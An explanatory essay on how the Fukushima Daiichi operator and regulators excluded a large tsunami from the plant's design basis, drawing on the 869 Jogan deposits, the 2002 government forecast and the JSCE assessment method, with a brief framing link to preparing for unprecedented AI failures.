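# How a Large Tsunami Was Ruled Out at Fukushima Daiichi, and What That Teaches About AI Failures Without a Track Record

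## What happened at Fukushima Daiichi, and what does it mean to rule out a hazard?

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed it left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, almost without electricity. The operators could not cool the reactors, the fuel in three of them melted, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned and ran the plant, had prepared it for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the wave was about 13 metres high at the shore.

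A 2002 government forecast allowed for an earthquake off Fukushima that could cause a large tsunami, and in 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could flood the ground on which the reactor buildings stood. The company and its regulator still did not include a tsunami of that size among the hazards the plant had to withstand. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence face a similar choice, since they must decide which failures to prepare for when some of the worst have never happened.

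### The accident

The earthquake struck at 14:46, about 180 kilometres from the plant, where the Pacific plate pushes under northern Japan. The Japan Trench, a long trough in the sea floor, marks the boundary. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, published *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report that about 180 experts from 42 countries had worked on. Its first technical volume gives the rupture as about 500 kilometres by 200. The earthquake and tsunami together killed more than 15,000 people along the coast.

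Three of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 3, were running, and Units 4 to 6 were down for refuelling and inspection. Sensors picked up the shaking and triggered the control rods, which stopped the nuclear chain reaction. Used fuel still gives off heat after the reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. Pumps and valves that need electricity have to carry this heat away for days and weeks. The earthquake cut every power line into the site, but the emergency diesel generators started. The IAEA found that, apart from a few operator actions delayed by aftershocks, the plant had so far responded as its designers intended.

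The first tsunami wave reached the plant about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It rose 4 to 5 metres, and the sea walls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second and largest wave came about ten minutes later, went over the walls and covered the site.

The tsunami wrecked the shoreline pumps that drew in seawater, which most of the diesel generators needed for cooling. It also flooded the lower floors of the buildings, which held many of the generators and the switchgear (the panels and breakers that connect a generator to the equipment it feeds). Three generators were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. Two of these stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. The third, on higher ground at Unit 6, kept running. It was the only generator left, though sources differ on how many were lost. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012),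 a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives eleven of the twelve in service at the time, while *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, by the tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), gives twelve of thirteen.

Units 1 to 5 now had no alternating current from the grid or from their own generators. Engineers call this a station blackout, and the plant's defence against it was batteries meant to last eight hours. In Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood knocked out the battery supply too, within 10 to 15 minutes. The control room of Units 1 and 2 lost its instruments, and operators searched for batteries, including those in their own cars, to restore some of the instruments. The blackout lasted more than nine days in Units 1 and 2 and more than fourteen in Units 3 and 4.

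The fuel did not last nearly that long. Acton and Hibbs compare estimates by TEPCO and the regulator, which put the start of fuel damage at three or four hours after the earthquake in Unit 1, about 43 hours in Unit 3 and about 77 hours in Unit 2. The overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres. In June 2011 the Japanese government estimated the release to the atmosphere at about 15 percent of Chernobyl's. By 2015, according to the IAEA, nobody had attributed a death to the radiation itself, but many evacuees were still living away from home.

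### The heights that decided it

Most of the argument about Fukushima depends on a few elevations. The plant's engineers measured them from a reference line at the port of Onahama, 50 kilometres to the south. That line is about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

| What | Height in metres |
| --- | --- |
| Design tsunami in the original permit, 1966 | 3.1 |
| Ground at the seawater pumps | 4 |
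| TEPCO's revised design tsunami, 2002 | 5.7 |
| TEPCO's revised design tsunami, 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground under the main buildings, Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Ground under the main buildings, Units 5 and 6 | 13 |
| Tsunami of 2011, just before it reached land | about 13 |
| Flooding on the site in 2011 | 14 to 15, over 17 in a few spots |

The last two rows describe the same wave. A tsunami keeps climbing when it meets a slope, and the highest ground it reaches, its run-up, can be well above its height at the shore. TEPCO and the Japan Society of Civil Engineers reconstructed the 13-metre figure by computer from the pattern of flooding, because the plant's sea-level gauge did not survive. The earthquake had also lowered the ground by about 0.66 metres, so the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at roughly 9.3 metres instead of 10 when the water arrived.

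On paper, the reactor buildings stood almost 4 metres above the worst wave in the design. The safety volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* calls this arrangement a "dry site", meaning that everything important to safety stands above the highest flood in the design and the plant needs no barrier to keep water out. The natural bluff at Fukushima was 30 to 35 metres high, and TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it. The IAEA concluded that TEPCO did this mainly because lifting cooling water to a lower site costs less, and the recent historical record gave the company no reason to worry about floods. But the pumps stood on ground at 4 metres, which from 2002 onwards was lower than TEPCO's own design tsunami.

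### Who was involved

Five Japanese bodies helped set or question these numbers. TEPCO ran the plant and did the calculations for it. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was the regulator until 2012. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate state body, wrote the guidelines that NISA used to review plants. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional society, published a method in 2002 for setting design tsunami heights at nuclear plants, and TEPCO and the other utilities all adopted it. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government-funded body created after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, issues earthquake forecasts.

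In July 2002 the Headquarters concluded, in what people now call the long-term evaluation, that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo. But the JSCE method, published the same year, included no earthquake source in the stretch of trench off Fukushima Daiichi.

### Design basis, credible events and screening out

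A plant's design basis is the set of events, each of a stated size, that it must withstand without losing its three safety functions, which are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat, and keeping radioactive material inside. The design-basis tsunami is one of these events, and its size is stated as a height in metres.

An event gets into the set if the people responsible judge it "credible". They assess how likely the event is and how good the evidence for it is, then decide whether that is enough. Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree on whether an event is credible.

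To screen out a hazard is to decide that it needs no further analysis and that the plant needs no protection against it. Every designer has to screen out some hazards. The IAEA lists large meteorites among the possible causes of a tsunami, for example, and no power station could be built to withstand every meteorite. TEPCO and NISA were therefore not at fault simply for screening hazards out, and should be judged on their grounds for doing so. There are three usual grounds.

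One is that the event has never happened there. This is easy to check and defend, but its strength depends on the length of the record. The earthquake data behind the plant's design began in 1611, which gives about 400 years. If a certain kind of earthquake comes at random, on average once every R years, the chance that a complete record of T years contains none is e^(−T/R). A 400-year record will therefore be blank about 67 percent of the time for a once-in-1,000-years event, and 96 percent of the time for a once-in-10,000-years event. An empty record of that length is decent evidence against earthquakes that come every century, but close to no evidence against the rare ones that a nuclear plant's designers are supposed to consider.

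Another ground for ruling out a hazard is that it is too infrequent. Analysts estimate how often per year the water should pass a given height, called the exceedance frequency, and drop the heights whose frequency is below some cut-off. The IAEA treats a recurrence interval on the order of 10,000 years as typical for the extreme events that a design should take into account. Japan had no such number for tsunamis. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 2006 guideline called for plants to withstand a tsunami that might come "very scarcely", without giving a frequency.

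A cut-off is useful only if the frequency compared with it can be trusted. In 2006 TEPCO tested a prototype method that put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. At the higher rate, the chance of one occurring in the plant's forty years of operation was about 1 in 2,500. It seems far more likely that the estimate was much too low than that the plant was extremely unlucky. TEPCO did not treat the result as the real frequency at the site.

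A hazard can also be ruled out on the ground that the science is too unsettled. According to the IAEA, one of TEPCO's reasons for not building interim protection after its 2008 calculation was that a great earthquake and tsunami of the year 869 needed more study before anyone applied it to a nuclear site. This can be a good reason, but it implicitly puts the burden of proof on those who want more protection, because the plant stays as it is while researchers disagree. The IAEA's safety standards, however, require margins large enough to cover the uncertainty in the hazard estimate, so the same doubt can also justify a higher wall.

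People also mix up the grounds for ruling out the tsunami. The IAEA reports that before 2011 Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, even though larger ones had struck elsewhere on the Pacific rim, in Chile in 1960 (magnitude 9.5) and Alaska in 1964 (9.2), before Unit 1 received its permit. That consensus was wrong, but a smaller earthquake could also have flooded the plant. TEPCO's 2008 calculation assumed one of about magnitude 8.3 in the trench off Fukushima, and it put water above the plant's 10-metre ground level. The mistake that mattered for the plant was therefore ruling out a magnitude 8 earthquake in that stretch of the trench.

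### Why a wrong exclusion costs more than a wrong estimate

The shaking on 11 March was also stronger than expected. Instruments at Unit 2 recorded a peak horizontal acceleration of 550 gal (centimetres per second squared), about a quarter more than the 438 gal estimated in the 2008 seismic reassessment. Yet the IAEA found no indication that the shaking had damaged the plant's main safety features. Acton and Hibbs, writing a year after the accident, thought that nobody could be sure until inspectors got closer to the reactors. The buildings probably held up because the design basis covered earthquakes and Japanese practice added a margin to the estimate. Designers had to use static loads three times those in the ordinary building code.

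Flooding causes damage more abruptly than shaking. A structure under somewhat more load than planned will usually bend or crack a little before it fails, but a flood that stops just short of a doorway does nothing to the room behind it, and a slightly higher one fills the room. Nuclear engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks*, a paper on the lessons of the accident, takes its definition from an IAEA standard, which describes a small change in one condition causing an abrupt and large change in the state of the plant. According to the paper, the radiological consequences at Fukushima Daiichi jumped by several orders of magnitude once the water went beyond the design tsunami and poured in at ground level. The plant had two such edges. Somewhere above 4 metres, the sea would reach the pumps the plant relied on to get rid of heat. Above 10 metres,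 it would reach the buildings that held the generators, switchgear and batteries.

A cliff edge makes any underestimate dangerous, whether or not someone has ruled out a hazard. Ruling one out also stops the usual process of correction. In 2009 TEPCO reran the JSCE method with newer data on the tides and the sea floor. The design height rose from 5.7 metres to 6.1, and the company raised the motors of the pumps that remove leftover heat from the reactors. An increase of only 40 centimetres led to this work because it changed the design basis. TEPCO's calculation with an earthquake off Fukushima gave 15.7 metres, more than 9 metres higher. That result led to a request for further study but, by March 2011, to no protection at all, because the earthquake was not among the events used to set the design basis.

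Ruling out a hazard can be harmless if another defence covers the gap. A plant that can withstand a long blackout can do so whether a tsunami or a fire caused it. Nuclear safety therefore relies on defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection that are supposed to fail independently of one another. At Fukushima Daiichi the layers failed together because the flood hit the normal equipment, the backup equipment and the emergency safety systems at once, and the eight-hour batteries were in its path too. Nobody had written a procedure for losing both the alternating current and the batteries, so the operators of Units 1, 2 and 4 had to start by working out their options.

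## What evidence of larger tsunamis existed before 2011?

The earthquake data behind the plant's design began in 1611, but written records of disasters on this coast are much older. On 13 July 869, a large earthquake struck north-east Japan. Researchers call it the Jogan earthquake, after the era in which it happened. Court historians in Kyoto wrote in an official chronicle, the *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku*, that people could not stay standing, that many buildings collapsed, and that the sea then flooded the land around the provincial capital and drowned about 1,000 people. That capital, Tagajo, was near modern Sendai, roughly 100 kilometres north of the site of Fukushima Daiichi.

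Researchers took this passage seriously well before TEPCO applied to build the plant. As Sugawara, Goto and colleagues recount in *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits* (2012), the first modern study appeared in 1906. In 1951, 15 years before Unit 1 got its permit, the seismologist Kawasumi published an estimate of magnitude 8.6, and in 1970 Usami and Kayano put it at 8.5. Both estimates relied on the chronicle and on comparisons with modern earthquakes in the region. In 1974 the Soviet researchers Soloviev and Go listed the disaster in their catalogue of western Pacific tsunamis.

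The chronicle was still weak evidence for an engineer at Fukushima. Its compilers did not record the height of the water or describe the coast further south. Both magnitude estimates were based on the damage around one town, and until the late 1980s nobody had another source to check them against.

They also looked inconsistent with the rest of the record, because the many earthquakes recorded along the Japan Trench since 1603 were of about magnitude 7 to 8. Forecasters usually assumed that great earthquakes recur in about the same place and at about the same size, as the geologist Yukinobu Okamura (2012) explains in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami*. In 1975 the seismologist Masataka Ando gave a reason to doubt this. He studied the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, which has a much longer written history, and argued that its segments sometimes break together and sometimes separately.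 They seem to have broken together in 1707, in two earthquakes about a day apart in 1854, and in two earthquakes two years apart in 1944 and 1946. If a plate boundary behaves like that, the largest earthquake in a few centuries of records may not be the largest it can produce. But Ando's evidence came from a different trench, and he gave no figure for the coast off Fukushima.

### Sand under the rice fields

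A tsunami that crosses a beach picks up sand and drops it on the land behind. If that land is a marsh, peat builds up over the sand and preserves it as a thin layer called a tsunami deposit. Much of the old marsh around Sendai is now rice paddy. Geologists began digging trenches there in the late 1980s, and in 1990 and 1991 two groups reported finding sand from the 869 tsunami.

River floods and storm surges leave sand too, so geologists look for other signs of a tsunami. A tsunami layer should run continuously across the plain, well away from rivers, and get thinner inland. It may also contain saltwater or brackish-water diatoms, which are microscopic algae with glassy shells. Later teams dug at more than 100 places on the Sendai plain and found that the 869 layer is 8 centimetres thick on average and 30 at most.

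Geologists date a tsunami's sand layer from the peat around it. Living plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. After they die, it decays at a known rate, so the amount left in a plant fragment shows its age. Fragments from just below and just above the sand give dates shortly before and after the wave, though contamination with older or younger material can cause large errors. The sand at Sendai also lies just beneath ash that the Towada volcano spread over the region in 915, which provides a second check on its date.

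In 2001 a team at Tohoku University published a fuller account. They had found three layers of sand under the Sendai plain and traced the one from 869 more than 4 kilometres inland. The older two dated from roughly 2,000 and 2,800 years ago, so large tsunamis seemed to come every 800 to 1,100 years. More than 1,100 years had passed since 869, and the team rated the possibility of another large tsunami on the plain as high. They also simulated the wave from an assumed magnitude 8.3 earthquake. In the simulation, the wave was up to 8 metres high at the shore of Sendai Bay.

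This was ten years before the accident, but the evidence was strong only around Sendai. At Soma, about 40 kilometres north of the plant, the team had found a layer 2 centimetres thick but could not show that it extended across the area. Their 8-metre figure was also for Sendai Bay, and a wave's height at one shore is a poor guide to its height 100 kilometres away.

### The forecast of July 2002

The government's long-term evaluation did not depend on the sand. The Earthquake Research Committee, the expert panel of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, explained its reasoning in *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* ("On the long-term evaluation of earthquake activity from off Sanriku to off Boso", 2002).

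The committee thought records from before about 1600 had probably missed some earthquakes, so it counted only later ones. It found three earthquakes of about magnitude 8 on the plate boundary close to the trench, off Sanriku in 1611 and 1896 and off Boso in 1677. The 1896 tsunami killed about 22,000 people. The committee classed all three as tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips more slowly than usual, so people on land may feel only mild shaking before a very large wave arrives.

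None of the three had happened off Fukushima. The committee considered whether Sanriku was special but decided it had too few cases to conclude that. The plate boundary near the trench had the same structure along its whole length, so the committee extended the forecast to all of it.

The committee then turned the count into probabilities. Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of one every 133 years. If they occur at random times, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−T/R), where R is the average interval. This gives about 20 percent over 30 years for the whole trench. But a single earthquake breaks only part of it. The 1896 rupture was about 200 kilometres long and the whole zone is about 800, so the committee assumed that any given stretch breaks a quarter as often, or about once in 530 years. That gives 6 percent in 30 years and 9 percent in 50. The committee expected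 the next such earthquake to have a magnitude of about 8.2 on a scale based on tsunami heights.

The Earthquake Research Committee warned that the shortage of data left errors in these numbers, and that anyone using them for disaster planning should keep this in mind. It began grading its confidence in its forecasts in 2003 and added grades to this 2002 forecast in a partial revision, *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009). On a scale from A (high) to D (low), it gave the location and probability of a tsunami earthquake a C ("somewhat low") and the size an A.

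Courts later split over how reliable the evaluation was. According to the committee's notes, the C meant that the probability rested on few past earthquakes and that new findings could change it a lot. The grade described how firm the number was, not how urgent the threat was. A poorly supported 6 percent might really be 2 percent or 15 percent, and low confidence alone gives no reason to pick the smaller one. After the disaster, the committee raised the figure for the whole trench only a little, from 20 to 30 percent, according to The Japan Times' *Tsunami probability raised to 30* (2011). The size estimate, which matters a great deal for the height of a sea wall, had the top grade from the start.

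A better objection is that the 1677 earthquake's source may have been closer to land, as some researchers thought. The committee noted this view but kept the earthquake in its count because two earlier studies had convinced it that this was clearly a tsunami earthquake. If the doubters were right, both remaining cases happened off Sanriku, which makes it more plausible that Sanriku is special. Even without 1677, the committee's method would still have given about a 4 percent chance in 30 years on a given stretch of the trench, since two earthquakes in 400 years, spread evenly over the trench, make one per 800 years on each stretch. But someone who rejected 1677 would also have had less reason to spread them evenly.

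Kunihiko Shimazaki (2020), in *Long-term forecast of earthquakes and nuclear power plants*, describes the 2002 evaluation as a published warning of a great tsunami earthquake. The evaluation itself is more guarded, because the committee presented it as a research assessment. Still, it was an official statement that a disaster like the one in 1896 could happen off Fukushima, and it included a probability.

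### What 400 quiet years were worth

The stretch of trench in front of the plant had produced no such earthquake in 400 years, but this was weak evidence that the forecast didn't apply to Fukushima. If a stretch breaks on average once in 530 years, as the committee estimated, the chance that 400 years pass without an earthquake is e^(−400/530), or 47 percent.

The zone is four rupture lengths long, and the committee had three earthquakes to place in it, so at least one of the four stretches had to be empty even if all were equally dangerous. It was also unsurprising that two of the earthquakes were off Sanriku. If each earthquake falls at random on one of four equal stretches, the chance that at least two of the three share a stretch is about 63 percent.

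The 400 years without a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima were still some evidence of safety, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose a cautious engineer starts out thinking it equally likely that the trench off Fukushima is like the rest and that tsunami earthquakes cannot happen there. A 400-year gap has a 47 percent chance if the first view is right and is certain if the second is. The engineer should therefore lower the probability of the first view from 50 percent to 0.47 / (0.47 + 1), which is 32 percent. Under that view, an event that comes once in 530 years has a 7 percent chance of happening during a plant's 40 years of operation, so the overall chance is 32 percent of 7 percent, or a little over 2 percent. The once-in-10,000-years benchmark allows 0.4 percent over the same 40 years.

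This calculation is limited because not every tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would put water on the plant's 10-metre-high ground, and because the starting point of 50 percent is arbitrary. Starting at 10 percent would give about 5 percent, and a 0.4 percent chance over the life of the plant, which is right at the benchmark. Comfortably dismissing the hazard required strong reasons, beyond the quiet record, to think that the stretch off Fukushima was different.

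Elsewhere in the same document, the committee itself made the mistake of judging a large earthquake fairly unlikely in a zone called central Sanriku because it knew of no past one there. It declined to calculate a probability from so little data. The Earthquake Research Committee's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価（第二版）について* (2011), a second edition written after the disaster, includes central Sanriku among the areas that ruptured in March 2011.

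### Larger earthquakes elsewhere

In the early 2000s researchers found Ando's pattern on another trench. Earthquakes of about magnitude 8 had struck the Pacific coast of eastern Hokkaido every few decades to a century. Geologists found tsunami sand much further inland than any recorded tsunami had reached. They inferred that neighbouring segments sometimes broke together, in earthquakes of about magnitude 8.5 that came roughly every 500 years. The last was in the 17th century, and nobody in Hokkaido had left a written account of it.

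Then, in December 2004, an earthquake of about magnitude 9.1 off Sumatra broke more than 1,000 kilometres of plate boundary and sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. Okamura regards it as proof that a boundary with a history of magnitude 8 earthquakes can produce a far larger one. Neither case showed that the Japan Trench would do the same, but together they removed much of the reason for assuming it could not. Some Japanese seismologists later blamed themselves for not making the connection. One of them, Oki, told The Washington Times (2011) that they should have "looked at what happened in 2004 in the Indian Ocean".

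### Turning sand into an earthquake

From 2004 the Geological Survey of Japan, part of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), studied the 869 tsunami in detail. Its geologists took samples from Ishinomaki, north of Sendai, to northern Fukushima. They found sand left by the tsunami 5 kilometres from today's coast at Ishinomaki and at least 4 kilometres from it on the Sendai plain. The coast has grown seaward since 869, and they worked out that the old shoreline was about 1 to 1.5 kilometres inland of the present one.

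The researchers worked backwards by trial and error, because the sand did not directly show what kind of earthquake had caused the tsunami. They assumed a fault with a particular position, length, width, depth and amount of slip, which engineers call a wave source model. From this they computed how the sea floor would move, how the wave would travel, and how far the water would run over the land as it was in 869. They then compared the simulated flood with the map of sand, changed the fault and tried again.

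Satake and colleagues published the main set of trials in 2008. They tried several types of earthquake, including a tsunami earthquake near the trench and a break within the Pacific plate, each of magnitude 8.1, and ordinary plate-boundary earthquakes on faults of different widths and depths. The survey eventually adopted a model with a fault 200 kilometres long and 100 kilometres wide, at a depth of 15 to 46 kilometres off Miyagi and Fukushima, with 7 metres of slip.

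Seismologists calculate the magnitude from those dimensions. They first multiply the area of the fault by the slip and by the stiffness of the rock to get the seismic moment. With a typical stiffness of about 4 × 10^10 pascals, the moment is 4 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^5) × (1 × 10^5) × 7, or about 5.6 × 10^21 newton-metres. The magnitude is (log₁₀ of the moment − 9.1) / 1.5, or about 8.4.

The researchers meant magnitude 8.4 as a minimum. They had chosen a fault whose flood just reached the edge of the sand, but water usually travels further than the sand. Surveys of modern tsunamis had found that sand reaches anywhere from about half the flooded distance to nearly all of it. The northern and southern ends of the flood were also uncertain, so the fault could have been longer. Okamura defends publishing the minimum because he thinks people would have ignored a larger estimate without clear evidence.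 That was reasonable for scientists protecting their credibility, but an engineer who took 8.4 as the size of the hazard would have been relying on a minimum.

By 2008 geologists had also found the sand much closer to the plant. Sugawara and colleagues list a site at Ukedo in the town of Namie, about 6 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, where the layer extended 1.4 kilometres inland from the old shoreline. The layer's highest point was less than 4 metres above sea level. The find showed that the Jogan tsunami had flooded land near the plant, but not that the water had reached 10 metres.

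South of the plant, several surveys, including one by TEPCO, found no sand from the Jogan tsunami of 869. Cliffs line much of that coast, and its few lowlands lie beside rivers, where floods and farming disturb the ground. Some sites had no suitable layer of the right age, and at others the radiocarbon dates were in the wrong order. Most of the researchers therefore left open whether the tsunami had reached these sites, and the lack of sand was weak evidence for a southern limit to it.

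In 2010 the survey's researchers reported a magnitude of 8.4 or more, with tsunamis of this kind every 450 to 800 years. Over a 40-year plant life, those intervals imply a chance of between 5 and 8.5 percent. Okamura gives an interval of about 500 years, and a 2008 study gave 600 to 1,300. Even 1,300 years implies a 3 percent chance in 40 years. These figures are for a tsunami large enough to leave sand across the plains. Working out whether such a tsunami would also flood the reactor buildings required a simulation at the plant.

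The survey submitted its results to the Headquarters in the spring of 2010, and the committee spent about a year assessing them as part of a new evaluation of the whole trench. According to Okamura, the committee would have announced the result in April 2011. He doubts that anyone can know how much this would have helped, since building defences takes time, but he thinks local people would at least have heard that a giant tsunami was possible.

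### How far the evidence fell short of the 2011 earthquake

No model of the Japan Trench from before 2011 had a magnitude 9 earthquake with a rupture 500 kilometres long. AIST's *Study on the 869 Jogan earthquake tsunami* puts its Jogan fault at about half the length and half the width of the 2011 rupture. Doubling both dimensions with the same slip would raise the magnitude from 8.4 to about 8.8, and greater slip accounts for the rest of the difference. Sugawara and colleagues note that the fault moved more than 24 metres in part of the area where the Jogan models had 6 or 7. They conclude that the 2011 earthquake released 8 to 10 times as much energy as their estimate for 869, and that an event of that size had not been predicted from the deposits. In *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について*, a note on the new forecast, the secretariat of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion admitted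 that its own method had not predicted one either.

It is less clear how much bigger the 2011 earthquake was than the one in 869. The two floods reached about the same line on the Sendai plain, but the coast had moved about a kilometre seaward between the two events. Allowing for that, and for floodwater travelling further inland than the sand it leaves behind, Sugawara and colleagues put the 869 flood at 70 to 88 percent of the 2011 one. A research project summarised in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, later applied the pattern of the 2011 rupture to the old deposits and estimated a magnitude of 8.8 for 869, well above the earlier estimate of 8.4.

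In 2011 the plates slipped both along the deeper part of their boundary, where the Geological Survey had put its Jogan fault, and close to the trench, where the 2002 committee had expected tsunami earthquakes. Before then, researchers had evidence for each and had modelled them as separate earthquakes of magnitude 8 or a little more, but nobody had combined the two in a single rupture.

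## How did the official method leave a large tsunami out?

TEPCO's engineers had to turn research on which earthquakes the Japan Trench could produce into one number, the height of the design-basis tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi. They set it in 1966 and raised it in 2002 and 2009, using better data and computing each time, but all three times they left out a large earthquake next to the trench off Fukushima.

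### From a measured wave to a simulated one

The first design height came from a measurement. The 1960 earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific that reached Japan 23 hours later and killed 138 people. It reached 3.122 metres at Onahama port, the highest level on record for the Fukushima coast according to TEPCO's *The scale of the tsunami far exceeded all previously held expectations* (2012), a statement defending the company's decisions. TEPCO used that level in its application for the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu object that estimating a flood to the nearest millimetre implies an accuracy nobody can achieve even today. The bigger problem is that the design height depended on the waves that had happened to reach one port.

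Japan's rules did not require more. As late as 1990, the Nuclear Safety Commission's design guideline covered tsunamis only in a catch-all clause on natural phenomena other than earthquakes, as Acton and Hibbs point out. Utilities worked out the tsunami height for each site themselves.

A tsunami in 1993 changed official thinking when it flooded parts of Okushiri, an island in the Sea of Japan, to 11 metres. The island had built a 4.5-metre seawall after a smaller tsunami in 1983. In 1998 seven government ministries and agencies told disaster planners to consider the largest conceivable tsunami as well as those in the historical record. In a statement defending its 2002 method after the Fukushima accident, JSCE wrote that it had developed the method from this idea and that no comparable system existed anywhere in the world at the time.

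TEPCO applied the method in 2002 and calculated design levels of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. The company responded by raising pumps, writing new procedures and making buildings watertight, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that credits TEPCO as its source. The 2009 update raised the top of the range to 6.1 metres.

### How the method worked

A committee of engineers and scientists with expertise in tsunamis wrote JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Its chairman was the tsunami engineer Nobuo Shuto, and its members included Kenji Satake, who later led the modelling of the 869 tsunami.

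The committee first left out tsunamis caused by volcanoes and meteorites because they are much rarer than those caused by earthquakes. It also dealt only with the height of the water, because it considered the force of the flow and the debris in it less important.

An engineer using the method starts with past tsunamis. They search the catalogues for the one that probably affected the site most, model its wave source, simulate the wave and compare the result with the heights recorded along the coast. Two statistics measure the fit. K is the average ratio of recorded to computed heights, and κ measures how widely the individual ratios scatter around that average. JSCE wanted K between 0.95 and 1.05, and κ below 1.45. If the scatter follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a κ of 1.45 means that about one recorded height in six is more than 45 percent above the computed one.

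This stage tests the simulation. The design tsunami comes from possible future earthquakes, which the engineer sets up as follows:

1. Divide the sea floor into regions and decide which types of earthquake each can produce. For the Pacific plate, JSCE's list of types included tsunami earthquakes.
2. Give each region a maximum magnitude from its own history. It must at least match the magnitude needed to reproduce the highest recorded tsunami from that region.
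3. Simulate the region's largest earthquake many times, changing the fault's position, depth, compass direction, dip and direction of slip. Where past earthquakes provide statistics on one of these factors, one standard deviation can serve as the range.
4. From all the runs, take the one that raises the water highest at the plant, and add the average high tide. (A separate run gives the lowest water, because the pumps need something to draw in.)
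5. Check that the result is higher than every past tsunami at the site.

For Fukushima Daiichi, the highest result, 5.7 metres, came from variations on a 1938 earthquake off Shioyazaki, on the Fukushima coast. According to a later TEPCO presentation, the tsunami accounted for 4.4 metres of this and the tide for the other 1.3.

### Where the trench off Fukushima dropped out

JSCE divided the sea floor along the Japan Trench and its northern continuation, the southern Kuril Trench, into eight regions, four of which matter here.

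| Earthquake that set the region's maximum | Fault length × width (km) | Slip (m) | Maximum magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1896, off Sanriku | 210 × 50 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| 1933, off Sanriku | 185 × 50 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 1938, off Fukushima | 100 × 60 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| 1677, off Boso | 200 × 50 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

The 1896 and 1677 earthquakes were tsunami earthquakes next to the trench. The 1938 earthquake happened on a deeper part of the plate boundary, nearer the land, and in JSCE's figures its seismic moment is about a fifth of the 1896 earthquake's. It was the only source the method supplied off Fukushima, and the weakest of the four. The method supplied no source on the shallow part of the boundary between the sites of the 1896 and 1677 earthquakes.

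The gap came from how JSCE defined regions. JSCE started from a published map that divided the seas around Japan into large blocks with similar geology. It noted that earthquakes of a given size and type had not occurred throughout each block, so it allowed smaller source areas based on where and how past earthquakes had happened. Nobody had recorded a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so that stretch of the trench got no source area and no maximum magnitude. If JSCE had assumed that the largest earthquake in a block could happen anywhere within it, the method would have come closer to the long-term evaluation, which the government published five months after JSCE's method.

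The later steps could not correct this, because they only shifted and tilted faults that the method had already provided. The final check did not help either. It compared the result with past tsunamis at the site, but JSCE let engineers leave out historical tsunamis with no recorded heights nearby, and the 869 tsunami had none near the plant.

JSCE openly stated its method's assumption that, on coasts where earthquakes recur along a plate boundary, the largest one in each region "would have already occurred". By the long-term evaluation's estimate, a 400-year record had nearly an even chance of missing a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so the assumption was unreliable for the hazard that mattered most to the plant.

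The method also treated the Japan Trench differently from the Nankai Trough, where Ando had shown in 1975 that neighbouring segments sometimes break together. JSCE's list of things to vary includes the combination of segments for the Nankai Trough, but has only a dash in that entry for the Japan Trench. TEPCO later argued that nobody could have foreseen the wave because the 2011 earthquake was like several wave sources acting at once. The JSCE method left out that possibility by having engineers assess each source individually.

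The method could also produce high numbers. Engineers used it at the Onagawa plant, further north on the same coast, and got 13.6 metres, because the sources there were the large Sanriku earthquakes.

### Was the method conservative?

TEPCO argues that the JSCE method gave cautious results, and there is some support for this. The method uses the worst of many runs instead of the average, and JSCE reported that its design tsunamis were on average twice as high as the historical ones. The 2002 height for Fukushima Daiichi is 1.8 times the 1960 level at Onahama, which is close to that average. The method also had a good reputation abroad, and JSCE records that the IAEA and the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited it in their own reports. JSCE also records that it became the basis for the tsunami chapter of a Japanese industry guideline in 2008.

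But the caution applied only to earthquakes that the method already included. Varying a fault's depth and dip allows for a magnitude 7.9 earthquake off Fukushima that causes an unusually large tsunami for its size, but not for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake. JSCE acknowledged that it did not consider uncertainty about magnitude directly, and argued that the other variations covered it indirectly. TEPCO's 2008 calculation, which gave 15.7 metres, suggests that those variations were unlikely to be enough at Fukushima Daiichi.

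JSCE also considered adding an explicit margin. It pointed out that even when a simulation reproduces old tsunamis well on average, there is a 50 percent chance that the true height was above the computed one. Scaling up the results would reduce that chance, but JSCE wrote that nobody had established how much to add, so it added nothing. This was a strange decision, because zero is also a choice of margin, and the least cautious one.

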